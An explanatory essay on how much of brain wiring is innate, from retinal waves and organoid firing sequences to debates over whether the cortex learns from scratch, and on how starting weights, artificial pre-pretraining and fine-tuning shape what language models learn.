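The genome can also produce activity that helps wire the brain. A mouse's eyelids stay shut for its first 14 days, but waves of electrical activity cross its retina long before they open. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* (2025) describes three stages of waves, which begin before birth, around birth and at about day ten. The stages depend on different chemical or electrical signals between cells. In the middle stage, a wave occurs about once a minute. The activity can travel on to the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem. Recordings cited in *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* show waves in both places with matching origins and directions.

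Suppose each of these waves keeps a given cell active for three seconds, and the two eyes produce their waves independently. Two neighbouring cells in one eye are then active together about 5% of the time, but two cells in different eyes only 0.25% of the time. If connections grow stronger when the cells at both ends fire together, this twentyfold difference is enough to sort the left eye's connections from the right eye's. Feller (2009), in *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections*, reports that this sorting fails when researchers disrupt the normal waves with drugs or genetic changes.

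The waves matter for only some features. Mice without a receptor needed for the early waves almost completely lose the retina's selectivity for horizontal motion, according to *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity*. The relevant cells are present and respond to light, but their preference for one direction is much weaker. Raising mice without visual experience has little effect on this selectivity. How the waves produce it is unknown. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* finds that neither the waves nor vision organize the retina's selectivity for the angle of a line.

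Some circuits develop without sight or any other neural activity. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, studied a reflex that makes young zebrafish turn and swim with moving stripes, which keeps them in place in a stream. Fish raised in darkness made 94.9% of their turns in the correct direction, compared with 96.7% for normal fish, and did almost as well on their first trial. The team raised other fish in a drug that blocks the electrical spikes neurons use to communicate. They kept the fish in the drug from 36 hours after fertilization, before spontaneous activity begins, until the sixth day. After the drug was washed out, the fish turned correctly 75% to 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for random turning. Their neurons also had the normal preferences for direction.

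These fish never swam more than half as often as normal ones. Bodily defects from the treatment probably contributed, but the circuits that set the rhythm of swimming may also need activity to mature. Vision also improves with use. In *Experience-dependent development of visual sensitivity in larval zebrafish*, responses to moving stripes became stronger between days five and seven in fish that had been able to see, but hardly changed in fish that had not. The basic circuit is therefore innate, and experience refines it.

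### Sequences in tissue that has never sensed anything

The fish reflex depends on older parts of the brain. Evidence about the cortex comes from brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. Organoids form working connections and fire spontaneously, but have no eyes, ears or skin. *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, a preprint by van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues updated in January 2025, reports recordings from eight human organoids, made with a chip that can monitor 1,024 sites at once. The neurons fired in bursts of several hundred milliseconds, separated by up to several seconds of relative quiet.

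On average, 28% of the recorded neurons fired at least twice in every burst. These "backbone" neurons peaked in much the same order each time, in one example across 46 bursts in three minutes. The order disappeared when the team shuffled the spikes while preserving each neuron's average rate and the tissue's overall rate, so firing rates alone can't explain it. Slices of cortex from young mice produced similar but less regular sequences. Flat cultures, which researchers make by separating the neurons of a mouse's cortex and spreading them on a surface, lose the tissue's organization and did not produce these sequences. They still fired in bursts, but their most reliable neurons all peaked together.

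The sequences therefore don't require sensory experience, and they probably depend on how the tissue grows. It is less clear whether they are innate in a stronger sense, because the organoids had been firing for months and this activity may have shaped their connections. The neurons' patterns did become more consistent from burst to burst as the organoids aged. Growing organoids with their spikes blocked, as Barabási and colleagues did with fish, would be a direct test. The preprint attributes the sequences to an "innate preconfigured architecture", but the abstract of van der Molen and colleagues' later *Nature Neuroscience* version omits the word "innate". The university's announcement, UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), makes a stronger claim than either, calling these instructions "for understanding the world"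 in its headline. But the organoids have no contact with an outside world, and nothing in them uses the sequences to stand for anything, so the sequences are not yet representations.

Studies of the hippocampus provide better evidence that such sequences are useful. Van der Molen and colleagues cite work on young rodents whose place cells fired in sequences during the third week of life. These sequences resembled those that later occurred when the animals ran along a track, and more experience during that week did not improve them. The adult brain also seems to match new experiences to existing sequences, which is called preplay. This resembles the small artificial network in which detectors formed on units that were already nearly right by chance.

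### Does most of the brain learn from scratch?

Byrnes hypothesizes that the cortex and striatum (about 80% of the brain's volume) and the cerebellum (about 10%) produce nothing useful until they learn to, whereas the brainstem and hypothalamus contain circuits that work from birth. He originally estimated that 96% of the brain learns from scratch, reduced this to "more than 90%" in 2024, and kept that figure in his January 2026 revision.

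Much of the evidence for innate behaviour fits this hypothesis. The zebrafish circuits are mostly in the midbrain and hindbrain. Zador gives the example of mice running from shapes that loom overhead, but Byrnes notes that the brainstem has its own detector for approaching birds, wired directly to a circuit for running away. He objects that Zador discusses innateness as though it were the same throughout the brain. They disagree mainly about whether the cortex also does useful things before it learns.

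Byrnes uses the behaviour of newborns as one line of evidence. If the cortex is useless at birth, other regions must control everything useful that a newborn does. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains control gradually over the first year and beyond. Some famous examples of newborn skill may not be real. Textbooks report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Even a real skill might be learned, since a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds and some learning can happen in the womb.

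Faces are a harder case. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any, and he suggests that circuits in the cortex may provide the basis for this preference. Morton and Johnson, whose 1991 work Byrnes also cites, proposed instead that a mechanism below the cortex turns newborns towards faces, and that the cortex learns from what they then look at. Both accounts predict the preference, so researchers would have to show which region causes it to decide between them.

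The next argument that the cortex starts without useful connections is based on its uniformity. Different areas handle vision, hearing, language and planning, yet they look broadly alike. Byrnes believes that they all run nearly the same algorithm, with different settings and connections. If so, most of the differences in what they do must come from what they have learned, just as one kind of transformer can learn to produce text, images or music. In the post's comments, a reader who knows neuroscience objects that areas differ in how they develop as well as in thickness. Even a uniform algorithm wouldn't prove that the cortex starts without useful connections, because two networks can share an architecture and a learning rule and still start from very different weights.

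Byrnes's most specific argument is about pattern separation. In several parts of the brain, large numbers of granule cells mix incoming signals in many different combinations, and later cells learn which mixtures are useful. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion granule cells. Even one bit of wiring information for each would take about six gigabytes, eight times what the genome can hold, so Byrnes infers that the exact connections are random within each small neighbourhood. Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a similar structure, which fits this inference. If the mixing is random, later cells must learn before they can use it, much as a random transformer could add numbers only after training had adjusted its embeddings.

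This is persuasive for the cerebellum but less so for the cortex. The same reader points out that neighbouring granule cells in the cortex tend to carry similar signals, so a later layer could be prepared for them even if the exact connections were random. The connections between these layers also don't appear to be random. And in animals that have never opened their eyes, neurons in the visual cortex already respond most strongly to lines at particular angles. But retinal waves occur even when the eyes are closed, so these responses may still be partly learned.

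The reader's more general objection is that natural selection should favour any head start. Animals have seen edges for as long as eyes have existed, so a cortex that began with edge detectors should have had an advantage. Byrnes replies that random mixing would make such a head start impossible. His reply applies only where the mixing occurs, and some areas of cortex, including the motor cortex, have few or no granule cells.

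It is also unclear what "random initialization" means in a brain. A computer sets a network's weights at one moment and trains them afterwards. In a brain, cells migrate, form connections, fire, and lose connections in overlapping periods, so there is no obvious point at which initialization ends. It could be when the first connections form, at birth, or "after college graduation". Byrnes suggests asking instead whether a program that did the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, could be one that learns from scratch. This test doesn't require choosing a starting moment, but nobody can run it yet.

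Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from years of explaining facts about the brain and behaviour by assuming the hypothesis is true. This is hard for others to evaluate, because a flexible enough framework can fit many facts. The evidence that output starts out useless is good for the cerebellum and for the newborn cortex's control of movement, but weaker for the sensory cortex and the hippocampus, where some order exists before experience.

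### Is evolution more like pretraining or a search for designs?

Byrnes compares evolution to a search over architectures, learning rules and reward signals, after which each individual trains its own weights. The term "evolutionary pretraining" implies instead that the cortex inherits something like the weights of a pretrained network, a view that leads to different predictions and that Byrnes rejects elsewhere.

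| | Evolution as pretraining | Evolution as a search for designs |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex before any learning | Already does useful work | Active, perhaps orderly, but not yet useful |
| Detailed wiring in genetically identical animals | Similar wherever it affects what the circuit does | Can differ without loss of ability |
| An area of cortex that receives an unusual input | Keeps much of its usual function | Learns a function that suits the new input |

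Experiments on ferrets bear on the last prediction. Mriganka Sur's group redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. By 2000 the group had shown that the ferrets' auditory cortex developed neurons that preferred lines at particular angles, and that the ferrets responded to the signals as light. This favours the search for designs. But the map of preferred angles was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex, so the two areas were not completely interchangeable.

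The genome is too small for evolution to be literal pretraining. A language model with 100 billion 16-bit weights carries 200 gigabytes from pretraining into post-training. That is more than 250 times the capacity of the human genome, even though the model has only about a thousandth as many connections as the brain. Zador likewise points out that engineers who reuse a trained network for a new task usually copy all or much of its connection table, whereas a parent can pass on only what fits in the genome. He describes evolution as an outer loop and each animal's learning as an inner loop nested within it. This is close to Byrnes's view, although Zador thinks the outer loop produces many more finished behaviours.

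Neither reading fits the whole brain. A brainstem reflex that works without practice is more like a fixed program than a learning algorithm. Retinal waves differ from both because they are, in effect, practice data supplied by the genome. If anything in an animal's life resembles pretraining, it is this early learning, because later learning starts from the connections it leaves.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

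Language models and animals get their information from very different sources. In pretraining, the prediction error on each token of text can adjust all the weights. Each life provides much less information for natural selection, essentially the number of offspring, and selection can change the wiring only through the genome. Zador points out that selection succeeds because it draws on quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Pretraining text was also written by people who had already learned a great deal, and it contains explanations, arguments and descriptions of what people want, which have no counterpart in a genome. A capability that took humans centuries to develop, such as algebra, can therefore be present in a base model but not in a newborn.

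Animals also have bodies, so their behaviour affects what they learn from. A chick that walks towards moving animals will see more of its mother, and a baby that turns towards faces will see more faces. A small innate preference can change most of the data that the rest of the brain receives. A language model in pretraining has no such influence, because its developers choose the text and its predictions don't change what text it sees next.

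Training a language model also follows a different order. The model usually learns to predict text first, and its developers add rewards for particular behaviour afterwards, when it already has concepts for most of what people write about. An animal has hunger, pain and other innate signals from the start, before its cortex has formed the concepts those signals will later involve. Byrnes observes that this limits what evolution can specify. The genome can't attach a reward directly to the concept of having many descendants, because there is no way to tell in advance which neurons will come to represent that concept, and some people never form it.

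## Can a useful starting point be built into a network on purpose?

Researchers can test how an artificial network's starting weights affect what it learns by preparing them in different ways and keeping the later training the same. Nobody can rerun an animal's evolution to see how a different inheritance would have changed what it learned.

### Tuning the starting weights

One method, meta-learning, uses two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary training on one small task, often for a single step. The outer loop tests the result on further examples of the same task, then adjusts the weights from which the inner loop started, so that the next task of this kind goes better. With θ for the starting weights and α for the step sizes,

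$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta), \qquad \min_{\theta,\,\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[L_{\text{test}}(\theta')\right]$$

The first formula is the inner step, where ⊙ means that each weight has its own step size. The second is the aim of the outer loop, which is a low error on new examples after that step, averaged over many tasks. The best-known version, MAML (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), tunes only θ.

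A network with three weights shows how a starting point can favour a rule without computing it. Let the output be $b(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2)$, and suppose every task is to return some multiple of $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$. The learner gets one example, in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. If the weights start at $a_1 = a_2 = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, a training step of size 1 changes only $b$, which becomes 2, so the network computes $x_1 + x_2$. This fits the example but is wrong whenever the two inputs differ. The outer loop reduces such errors by raising the starting value of $a_1$ and lowering that of $a_2$. From $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 0$ and $b = 0$, the same step on the same example gives $2x_1$. Both networks return zero for every input before training, but only the second learns the right rule from the example.

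A useful starting point can greatly reduce the amount of training data a network needs. Bencomo and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by McCoy, Grant and others in which a network that started with meta-learned weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture needed roughly 20,000 when it started with random weights.

McCoy and Griffiths later used meta-learning to transfer a Bayesian learner's prior, which gave a probability for every possible language, into a network. They drew many artificial languages from this prior and made each one a task for the inner loop. The outer loop then found starting weights that let a network learn such languages from a few examples. The resulting network favors roughly the same languages as the Bayesian learner, although nobody wrote these preferences into its weights directly.

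### Can any architecture acquire any bias?

These experiments compared different starting weights within one architecture. Bencomo and colleagues instead tested whether very different architectures could acquire the same bias. They meta-trained 430 models of four types: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs (which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory). The tuned models all did about equally well on the rules about coloured shapes described earlier, but two other tasks were harder.

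In the first, a network was given a few noisy examples and had to predict the remainder when a number below 100 was divided by an unknown divisor. The team meta-trained networks on odd divisors up to 40 and tested them on even ones. With 20 examples, the average squared error was between 0.9 and 2.5 for the meta-trained networks and between 5 and 35 for networks trained for ten steps from random weights, which began to overfit if trained longer. But when the team meta-trained only on divisors up to 20 and tested on 21 to 40, every architecture failed badly.

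The second task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. A network was given five examples of each of 20 new characters and had to identify further examples of the same characters. Random guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

| Accuracy on new alphabets (%) | Random start, 200 steps | Start tuned on 30 alphabets, one step | Start tuned on 12 ancient alphabets, one step |
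|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| Convolutional | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |

With broad practice, the transformer came close to the convolutional network, even though it has no built-in filter that works the same way at every position. With practice on ancient alphabets alone, the transformer lost 34 points and the convolutional network lost five. The number of alphabets doesn't explain this, because seven Middle Eastern ones were enough to keep the transformer at 89.6%. Tuned weights can only supply regularities that were present in the practice tasks, whereas the convolutional network's filter is built in. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with the starting weights. Their conclusion fits the transformer's results much better than the LSTM's, which stayed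 poor even after tuning.

### Artificial data before text

Meta-learning needs a large supply of small tasks, and each adjustment of the starting weights requires running the inner loop again. A simpler method is to train a language model on artificial data in the ordinary way, then pretrain it on text as usual. Researchers call the first phase pre-pretraining.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on strings of brackets before training them on ordinary web text. In the simplest version, brackets must close in the reverse of the order in which they opened, as in "([{}])", which resembles the way clauses nest inside sentences. In the version that worked best, every bracket must still close but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". A model with a billion weights, trained first on about 30 million tokens of these strings, needed 1.10 billion tokens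 in total to reach the loss that a model trained only on text reached after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. Each bracket token therefore replaced about 17 tokens of text. Past a certain amount, more bracket training made the model worse at text.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or merging two lists. The models then needed 55% of the usual data to reach the same loss on natural language, 67% on computer code and 86% on informal mathematics. *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes training a model on formal logical derivations before text. In a run of 100 billion text tokens, that model reached an average accuracy of 0.8 with 36 billion fewer text tokens than a model without the logic training.

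The data furthest from language came from cellular automata, grids of cells that all change state by the same local rule. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used grids of 12 × 12 cells with ten possible states per cell, and a small random network as the rule. Every sequence had a new rule, so the model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. After training on 164 million tokens of this data, models of up to three billion weights learned text 1.3 to 1.6 times faster and ended with 4–6% lower perplexity (the number of equally likely options that would match a model's uncertainty about the next token). This first phase also helped more than one using 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. Gains on reasoning tests were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts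 rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

### Finding what made the difference

In ordinary pretraining, attention heads and grammatical skills develop together from the same text, so observing them can't show whether the heads helped the skills form or the text produced both. With pre-pretraining, the heads can develop before the skills. If two groups of models have the same architecture and are trained on the same text, and differ only in their earlier training, then any consistent difference between them at the end must come from that earlier training.

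The benefit could still come from something trivial about the practice phase, such as extra training of any kind. Hu and colleagues tested this by replacing the brackets with random strings, and models trained on these did worse than models with no practice. They also generated strings that matched how often single brackets, pairs or triples occur but ignored the rule that every bracket must close. These helped less than real bracket strings, though the strings that matched triples came closest. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order within their practice sequences, and the benefit on small algorithmic tasks disappeared. Most of it also disappeared when they instead shuffled the trained weights within each layer. This keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so the sizes alone could not explain those gains.

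Researchers can also trace the effect to parts of the network. Hu and colleagues found the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets, then trained the whole model on text. Afterwards, the model predicted text better with only those heads switched on than with a random half or the other half. The model had therefore reused the bracket heads for text, which is direct evidence of new skills developing from earlier structure.

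Another test keeps the practised weights in one type of layer and resets the rest to random values. Lee and colleagues found that the attention layers accounted for most of the benefit. Jiang and colleagues found the same for code, but for natural language the fully connected layers between the attention layers mattered more. The two groups used different practice data, which might explain the disagreement. In a small test by Jiang and colleagues, a model that had practised copying had to recall an item from a list. Keeping only the practised weights in its attention layers made it 80 percentage points more accurate than keeping all the practised weights, so the other practised weights were interfering with recall.

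### Do the savings hold up?

Later in 2026, two groups obtained much less favourable results. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the bracket experiment on languages from four families and found that the gains depended heavily on the set-up and the random seed. Practice with 128 types of bracket did help fairly consistently for small models with one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

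Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, identified a more basic problem. They first reproduced one of the cellular automata experiments and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. In that set-up, the random starting values of the embeddings came from a bell curve of width 1. When the team narrowed it to 0.02, the ordinary model improved by 9.0% and the advantage of the automata vanished. The practice had caused an improvement in the original set-up, but so did a different choice of random numbers that contained no information about grids or rules. Part of what the practice did may have been to make up for a poor random start. The shuffling test of Jiang and colleagues doesn't exclude this, because it compared practised weights with scrambled ones and did not search for better random ones. (Stern and colleagues, for their part, did not retune the amount of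 practice for the narrower embeddings.)

Stern and colleagues also questioned the comparison with natural text. Earlier studies had first trained their controls briefly on natural text instead of the artificial data, then restarted the learning-rate schedule and reset the optimizer before the main run. Stern and colleagues found that resetting the optimizer made the control worse, so the artificial data may have outperformed a weakened control.

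With well-chosen starting weights, practice on brackets or automata still helped models that were then trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, an amount comparable to a person's experience of language. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. When the practice counted toward a fixed computing budget, it never gave a net benefit. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, training on them repeatedly gave a lower loss than using part of the budget for artificial data. An 881-million-weight model trained on 50 billion tokens showed no benefit either.

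One reason may be that the models began to lose their ability to predict the practice data as soon as they switched to text. Even models that practised on computer code got worse at code, although code shares much of its vocabulary with text. This forgetting might not matter if the models kept some more general skill, as the reused attention heads suggest. Mixing the artificial data into the whole run prevented the forgetting but did not clearly improve the result on text.

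*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports a benefit that this kind of measurement could miss. Small models spent 1% of their training tokens on tracking a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. They had about the same perplexity on text as ordinary models but scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require linking several facts. Practice on a queue, where the first item added comes off first, did not produce the same gains, and neither did later exposure to the stack task. Mixing the stack task into the text was much less effective. If this holds up, timing matters here as it did for the networks trained on blurred photographs. Stern and colleagues did not test the stack task, and their broad benchmark averages could hide a gain limited to one kind of question. On current evidence, artificial practice can change what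 a model learns later, but the large savings in text reported at first probably depend on weak baselines.

### Compressing a network into a genome

The methods so far produce a full set of starting weights, which an animal could not inherit because its genome is too small to list them. Zador and his colleagues imposed a similar limit on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They gave every unit in a network a binary label, a rough analogue of the molecules that mark a neuron's surface. A second, much smaller network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. This "genome" has too few weights to store every connection separately, so it has to encode rules that each cover many of them.

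The algorithm trains the large network on its task for several steps, then trains the genome to reproduce the resulting weights. The genome's imperfect copy becomes the large network's new starting point, and the cycle repeats. The aim is a large network that performs well as soon as the genome generates it.

For handwritten digits, a genome of about 2,000 weights generated a network of 600,000 weights that classified 94% of test images correctly without further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. With more than thousandfold compression, the generated network still got 79% right. On small photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than its network gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. Shuffling the generated digit weights reduced the starting accuracy to chance, but the shuffled network still learned much faster than an ordinary random one. The starting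 accuracy therefore depended on how the weights were arranged, while their values alone accounted for some of the faster learning.

Whether the inherited structure helped with a new task depended on the task and the layer:

- A network generated for digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than a random one, as if it first had to undo what it had inherited.
- A network generated for photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that received a direct copy of all the trained weights.
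- When only the first layer came from the photographs, the genome's version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data and the direct copy after 4.8. Inheriting only the last two layers was worse than starting at random.

The team also trained a simulated cheetah to run. Ordinary networks often found odd ways to move, such as sliding along upside down, which earned as much reward as running. Networks generated by a genome ran conventionally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. In this small case, the limit on the starting weights affected both how the network earned its reward and how quickly it adapted.

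The team acknowledges that the procedure is not a realistic model of evolution. What a network learns goes straight back into its genome, as in Lamarck's theory that parents pass on the traits they acquire.

### Selecting for the ability to learn

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint from the Princeton Neuroscience Institute with public reviews in *eLife*, describes evolutionary conditioning, a method without this feature. Every network in a population trains briefly, and those that perform best afterwards become parents. Their offspring inherit the weights the parents had before training, plus a little random noise, so learned weights never pass to the next generation. Selection therefore favours starting points that lead to good learning.

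After 2,000 generations, such a network could balance a pole for no longer than an untrained one. On a plants-and-animals task like the canary and salmon example, 4,000 generations did not improve the starting score either, but the networks needed only 148 training passes to master the task, down from about 1,600. The conditioned networks also no longer learned broad categories before fine ones.

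The reviewers were interested but not convinced. One called the computational framework incomplete and asked for a comparison without selection, to show how much selection contributed. The other considered the algorithm a rediscovery, since earlier researchers had combined MAML with an evolutionary outer loop, and suspected that the results depended strongly on the settings. This reviewer also suggested that the stages might be missing because evolution had pushed the representations of all the items apart, leaving an easier problem with no hierarchy to learn in order.

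Accumulated noise could explain much of this. In the plants-and-animals task, weights began between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Even if selection had no effect, 4,000 generations of this noise would increase the standard deviation of the weights to about 0.63, roughly eleven times the original. Large starting weights tend to produce lazy training, in which a network reuses its random features. In the most evolved networks, the distances between items in the hidden layer stayed nearly constant during later training, as expected in lazy training. Running the same number of generations with parents chosen at random would show whether selection built a useful starting point or the weights merely grew.

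## What does fine-tuning on examples change in a pretrained model?

A language model learns much more from pretraining on ordinary text than it could from pretraining on brackets or cellular automata. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers may therefore add little, and might mostly train the model in which of its existing abilities to use.

### A thousand examples

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and called the result LIMA. People judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, a much more heavily post-trained model, in 43% of comparisons. The examples contained about 750,000 tokens, and LLaMA's pretraining text was nearly two million times as long. LIMA's knowledge of history, medicine and programming must therefore have come almost entirely from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues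 proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people.

How much people like an answer depends heavily on style, so reasoning is a harder test of the hypothesis. In early 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 difficult questions with long worked solutions written by a Google model. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it keep working past the point where it would have stopped. It scored higher than o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), treats pretraining as the foundation for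 learning to reason from so few examples.

Other explanations remain. Alibaba had already post-trained the starting model, so some of the ability may have come from that phase and not from pretraining. Long solutions also give a model more computation per question, and a model that had only learned to keep going and check its work would score higher with no better grasp of mathematics. And the solutions came from a stronger model, so they could have brought in methods the smaller one lacked. As Li and Liu point out, imitation sets no ceiling of its own, because what a model can learn from examples depends on where the examples come from. (The test was also small. With 30 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about nine points.)

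If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning should be a poor way to add what pretraining left out. This seems to be true for facts. Yang describes learning new knowledge from small, specialized collections of text as highly inefficient. He proposes generating a large and varied body of text from the small collection and training on that.

### Inside the fine-tuned model

A better score doesn't show whether fine-tuning built a new mechanism or improved an old one. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) looked for the mechanism behind one skill, entity tracking. The model reads something like "The apple is in box F, the key is in box B" and has to complete "Box B contains the". Models fine-tuned on mathematics do this much better than the original model.

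The team first found the circuit, a set of attention heads that together do the task, in the original model. It tracks the position in the text where the correct item appeared. Mostly the same circuit did the task in the fine-tuned versions, and in the same way. With the fine-tuned weights, the original circuit's heads alone did better than the whole original model. The team also copied activity from the fine-tuned models into the original and traced most of the gain to better handling of positions. Fine-tuning had therefore strengthened an existing mechanism. But the original model could already track entities to some extent, so the study can't show what fine-tuning does when there is no mechanism to strengthen.

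*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) studied cases where fine-tuning seems to remove or replace an ability. It used artificial tasks with known procedures, so it could check what a model could still compute. For example, a model that counts the a's in a string might be fine-tuned to always answer zero. Fine-tuning could destroy the counting, or leave it intact and cancel the result in the last step. The model would answer zero either way, but in the second case the count would still be readable from its internal activity, and deleting the last step would restore the count to the output.

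Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities and typically added a minimal transformation, which they called a wrapper. When they trained a model further on a task where the hidden ability was useful, it started using that ability again within a few training steps, whereas a model that had lost the ability would have needed to relearn it.

Large language models are too complicated for such a complete check, so researchers compare their features before and after post-training. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits the activity $h$ in a layer into separate features:

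$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed pattern of activity, and $f_j$ is how strongly that pattern is present. On any given text, most $f_j$ are zero. Researchers can train the autoencoder on a base model and then apply it, unchanged, to the post-trained version. If the sum still comes close to $h$, the old features still make up most of the activity. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) cite several studies in which this transfer usually worked well, including one on a model from Anthropic, where they work. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) found something similar after reward-based training. Most concepts kept nearly the same region of activity, and a few became more sharply defined in particular layers.

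Marks and colleagues add that post-trained models have some new representations, and that these may be harder to interpret than the reused ones. If so, researchers would mostly find reused features even if new ones were common. An autoencoder that transfers well can also miss an important change, because its accuracy is measured as an average. A new feature that accounts for 1% of the activity could determine whether the model answers a question or refuses, and an autoencoder that missed it would still look accurate.

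### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

Another way to ask how much fine-tuning adds is to restrict how much it can change. Instead of adjusting every weight, one can adjust a short list of numbers z and spread their effect over all the weights through a fixed random matrix P:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length of the shortest list that gets close to the result of full fine-tuning, usually 90% of it. In 2020 Aghajanyan and colleagues reached that level with only 200 numbers when they trained RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, to recognize whether two sentences mean the same. They also found that larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions after the same number of pretraining steps. (Always answering "yes" is right about two-thirds of the time on this test, so 90% of the full score is less impressive than it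 sounds.)

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* avoids this problem by measuring the gain over the pretrained model instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights gave up to half the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands gave 95% of it. The pattern held across several model families and kinds of task. A hundred 16-bit weights hold 1,600 bits, so up to half the gain from fine-tuning can fit in the space of a 200-character prompt. The strong lottery tickets in random networks, by contrast, required choosing whether to keep or remove every connection.

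Engineers use a related restriction to save memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which a Microsoft team introduced in 2021, freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Training only A and B often works about as well as full fine-tuning.

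A small change in the weights can produce a large change in ability. For example, a unit that adds two bits and answers yes if the sum is above 0.9 computes "at least one", but raising the threshold to 1.1 makes it compute "both". More realistically, the lazy image networks described earlier went from guessing to about 60% accuracy while their weights hardly moved. A low-rank change can also hold a lot of information. Applying the LoRA update above to four matrices in each of 32 layers gives 8.4 million trainable numbers, or about 17 megabytes, roughly three times the size of Shakespeare's complete works.

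The amount of information needed is therefore better evidence for elicitation than the size of the change. But even needing very little information shows only that the model learned most of what it needed during pretraining, because a very short instruction might switch on a complete skill or connect two skills that the model had never used together.

### Can fine-tuning teach a new skill?

Some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model a new ability comes from chess. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Donoway and others in which small pretrained models appeared to learn from scratch how to solve difficult chess puzzles after fine-tuning on them. But we can't tell from success on the puzzles alone whether fine-tuning taught the models this ability or elicited one they already had.

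Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell the two apart by how many bits of useful information the model takes from its examples. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, its loss is −log₂ p bits. An answer with probability 1/8 costs three bits and a certain one costs nothing. The excess description length, EDL, adds up the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, then subtracts what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

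$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights before example i, $\theta^*$ the final weights, and $L_{\text{test}}$ the average loss on new examples. The EDL excludes memorized answers. If the training labels are random, nothing the model learns from them carries over to new examples, and the EDL is close to zero however long the training lasts.

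Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3 bits per puzzle and end at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. The fast model reaches 0.5 after the first ten examples, as if they had only shown it what to do, so its EDL is 10 × 2.5 = 25 bits. The slow model improves steadily throughout, and its EDL is about 1,250 bits. After 100 examples, the EDL per example is 0.25 bits for the fast model and 0.125 for the slow one, so a single early measurement would be misleading. By 1,000 examples, the EDL per example has fallen to 0.025 bits for the fast model and risen to 1.25 for the slow one. Donoway and colleagues take a steady fall in EDL per example as a sign of elicitation and an early rise as a sign of teaching.

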